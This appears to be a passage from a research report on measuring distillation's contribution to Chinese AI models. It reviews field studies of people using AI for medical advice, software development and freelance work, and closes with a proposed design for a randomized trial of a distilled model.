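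The accused companies' behaviour may be more telling than what researchers say about the best teachers. SCSP reports that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. If that is accurate, people at MiniMax believed the newest model was worth having. They could have been wrong, or wanted it for other work, such as cleaning up existing data.

Trends over time don't settle the matter either. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. The possible reasons given include distillation, the greater ease of following than leading, training aimed at a very visible index, and the selection of the two fastest-growing Chinese companies for the comparison. On the Epoch index, SCSP's own chart shows Chinese models closing to about 3 points behind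 in January 2025, then falling back to about 9 points behind by November. The two indexes therefore differ on whether Chinese models were catching up that autumn. SCSP accepts that benchmark data can't separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation.

### The missing comparison

To measure distillation's contribution, a developer would have to train three copies of the same base model through its full recipe, including reinforcement learning, and change only the source of the early examples. One copy would get Claude's outputs, another would get the same number of examples from an open-weight model or the developer's own earlier model, and the third would get none from any teacher. The developer would then test all three on tasks that nobody had used in training.

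The copy with a substitute teacher matters most, because a company that lost access to Claude would still use synthetic data. In the example above, the model scored 60 with a teacher's outputs and 30 without any. Suppose the teacher was Claude and an open-weight teacher would have brought the model to 57. If the best models improve by three points a month on this test, using Claude puts the model ten months ahead of where it would be with no teacher, but only one month ahead of where it would be with the open-weight teacher. Lambert and the American officials could then both be right about distillation, since he doubts the value of the newest proprietary teachers and they are impressed by the value of teachers in general.

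No Chinese developer has published such a comparison, and Anthropic's records can't provide one because they show only the outputs it sent, not how anyone used them. The closest public work, by Guha and colleagues, changed the teacher while holding nearly everything else fixed, but it used small models and stopped before reinforcement learning. If access were successfully blocked and the affected companies then fell further behind, that would provide a rough test. The result would still be hard to interpret because the companies' chips, training environments and staff would be changing at the same time.

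## Studies of people and firms using the models

An accurate benchmark score can still be a poor guide to how useful a model will be. Even a held-out benchmark usually tests the model alone, on a clearly written task. In real use, a person has to explain the problem and decide what to do with the answer. When a high-scoring model disappoints, it may lack an ability that the work requires, or the test may have measured something else. The user may also work poorly with the model, or the model may speed up one stage of a job while the rest of the organization works no faster.

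### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. The team, mostly at Oxford, gave each person one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

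The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. A control group used their usual methods, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model was right by itself and how often its replies to a participant included a relevant condition.

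| Model | Right action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants did much worse than the models they used. With every model, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. If a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

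The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation with users. The team read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16. The user added more information later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

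More than half of the total loss came later, when participants failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they did barely better than random picks from the models' suggestions would have.

The models named conditions very well on their own, so lack of medical knowledge can't explain the failure to name them when people used the models. The main problem was how people and models worked together. But doctors are trained to ask about symptoms that a patient doesn't think to mention, and a test that supplies the whole case doesn't measure that skill. Even with the full scenario, the models' advice on what to do was right only 56% of the time, so their own judgement was also a limit.

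Standard tests predicted this poorly. The team tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The team also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

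The participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might try harder or notice things that a written scenario leaves out. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do any better.

### Experienced programmers

Programmers know their subject much better than these participants knew medicine, but they can also misjudge how much a model helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was,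 most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

**change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1**

and adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. Allowing AI increased the time by 19%, so a task that would have taken two hours took about two hours and 23 minutes. With so few developers, the estimate is rough, and the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

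The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

Several things help explain why AI didn't save these developers time, even though leading models could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified at the time. The developers' projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and they said the models lacked information about the projects' unwritten rules. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. In a preliminary test on some of the same projects, agents could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation. The models therefore lacked some abilities that the work required, and SWE-bench doesn't test for all of them. The developers were also free to work without AI on any task, but they probably used it too often because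 they mistakenly believed it saved time.

The gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust surveys. In May, METR (2026) reported that people estimated AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The trial was under way in March 2025, and developers in it were slower with AI. The survey respondents were different people and estimated value rather than speed, so the results don't strictly conflict. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

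METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when developers had started to use agents that work more independently, such as Claude Code. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

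METR considers this experiment unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer holds back all the tasks AI would speed up, the measured speedup will be zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, which is reasonable, but the data can't show how much larger.

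### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

In March, METR (2026) looked more directly at what a SWE-bench Verified score means. It asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each solution into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

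Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34%, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were poorly styled or ignored the project's standards, which the tests don't measure. Others broke other parts of the software or didn't properly fix the problem, which are failures of ability that the tests missed.

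The models had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a solution after a reviewer comments. METR expects better instructions and feedback would fix many of the problems, so the 24 points partly reflect how the researchers used the models. The maintainers also couldn't run the usual automatic checks.

Automatic tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, but this seems to have been rare in METR's sample. For 27 problems, maintainers reviewed some of the solutions that the tests had rejected, and they found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

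### Faster coding inside a company

A developer may get faster without the company gaining as much. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging it into the software.

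By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Other things also changed at the company over that period, so to isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use hadn't changed that month. By this measure, AI had multiplied output by about 1.46, compared with the overall increase of 2.09 times.

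Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. This could mean that people learn to work better with the tools, or that productive developers use AI more. The size of the effect is also uncertain, as estimates of the average gain from adoption using other methods range from 14% to 42%.

The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in code from before 2022, though the second figure could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older code fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, old projects. The models may be less able to work with such code, but the older projects also used different programming languages.

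The clearest limit was the organization's capacity to review code. Pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The company increasingly used AI to review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

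Developers didn't undo a larger share of the changes afterwards. This is fairly weak evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were now reading less of the code. He and colleagues also had no measure of what the extra code was worth. They did find that pull requests had become larger and new features had increased, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

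### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of the process. They combined public activity on GitHub, where many developers store their code, with Microsoft's records of AI use by more than 100,000 people. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows how much output grew after developers adopted all three kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work independently.

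| Output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since a model can write ten lines where one would do. But the gain keeps shrinking even among more meaningful measures, from 180% for commits to 30% for releases.

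Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate that the two have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without more human effort. If code and effort have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of one stage is

**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

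When code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to 1.26, because people still have to review the code and prepare the release.

The estimates fit this explanation but don't prove it. Developers may also have used agents to start small projects they never meant to release. In that case, the extra code would reflect easier experimentation more than slow reviewers.

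The researchers also examined Apple's and Google's app stores and two other software sites. Releases of new apps had risen on most of them since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

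### Paid freelance work

Other researchers have tested whether an agent can do a whole paid job by itself. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying examples of past work from freelancers. The projects include architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. A typical one had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

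The agent receives the client's instructions and files and produces the finished work. Trained evaluators compare it with what the freelancer delivered. The agent succeeds if its work meets the instructions at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The team keeps 230 of the projects private to prevent leaks.

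In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Models already scored very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the gap between their test scores and their performance on paid work was very large. No user or colleague was involved, so either the agents had to lack ability or the tests had to measure something else, and probably both were true. Most earlier tests of agents involved software, research or writing, while many of these projects required drawings, 3D models or video.

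The gap then narrowed quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reported 16.1%, possibly because that figure covers only the private projects. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%, or nearly 100 projects, for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

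Chance can't explain a rise of this size, because the standard error on 240 projects is about three points. Better software around the models may explain part of it, since the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolding for its 2026 tests than for earlier ones. Anthropic also chose the settings for its own model. But Anthropic listed scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than eight times the best result from a year before, so the improvement isn't limited to one model.

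Developers now report the index when they release models, which gives them a reason to train on similar projects, and they can do so even though the index's own projects are private. The index also leaves out any project that requires talking to the client, so it doesn't test whether agents can handle the kind of incomplete information that caused trouble in the medical study. It counts a $50 project the same as a $10,000 one, so 41.3% of projects may be a much smaller share of the money.

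Because of this rise, older field studies may not describe current models. METR's first trial and the medical study both used models from 2024 or early 2025. The freelance results improved quickly because they required only a more capable model. Problems in how users and models interact may take longer to fix, and a company with too few reviewers will still have too few after its developers get a better model.

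### What a field trial of a distilled model would need

These studies provide very little evidence about imitation, because none of them compared a student with its teacher. Most looked at people using whichever leading model they preferred. The medical study assigned people to three different models, but these were not a student, its teacher and its base model, so the results can't show what one model gained by copying another.

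That study also shows how comparing users' results can hide a difference between models. GPT-4o chose the right action 16 points more often than Llama 3 when each worked alone, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. If a company gave half its staff a distilled model and the other half its teacher, the two groups might do equally well because both were waiting for the same reviewers. The company could reasonably buy the cheaper model, but it couldn't conclude that the distilled model was as capable as its teacher.

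A useful trial would have separate groups of people use a model and a student trained on its outputs, such as DeepSeek's R1 and its 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, which anyone can download. A third group should use a model trained from the same base without R1's outputs, to show what the student could have learned anyway.

The researchers would have to choose the tasks before assigning the models at random, and stop participants from dropping tasks when they got a model they didn't want. All three models would need the same interface and tools, and participants shouldn't know which one they had. The tasks should include work that the student's training data didn't cover, because broad imitation has usually failed there. Experts who didn't know which model had helped would check the work for errors, since a student that has copied its teacher's style could otherwise do well just by pleasing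 its users. The researchers would also run each model alone on the same tasks, to see whether a difference in ability disappeared when people used the models.

Such a trial would have to be large. If about half of the tasks succeed, the number needed for each model is roughly

**n = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²**

where d is the smallest difference that the trial should usually detect. For a difference of five percentage points, that is 1,600 tasks per model, more than six times as many as in METR's first trial.

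Measuring the share of the gap closed would take even more tasks. Suppose people succeed on 40% of tasks with the model that had no teacher, 47% with the student and 50% with the teacher. By these figures, the student has closed 70% of the gap. But with 1,600 tasks per model, its seven-point gain could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10.5 points. Even if the ten-point gap were known exactly, the student could have closed as little as 35% of it or all of it.
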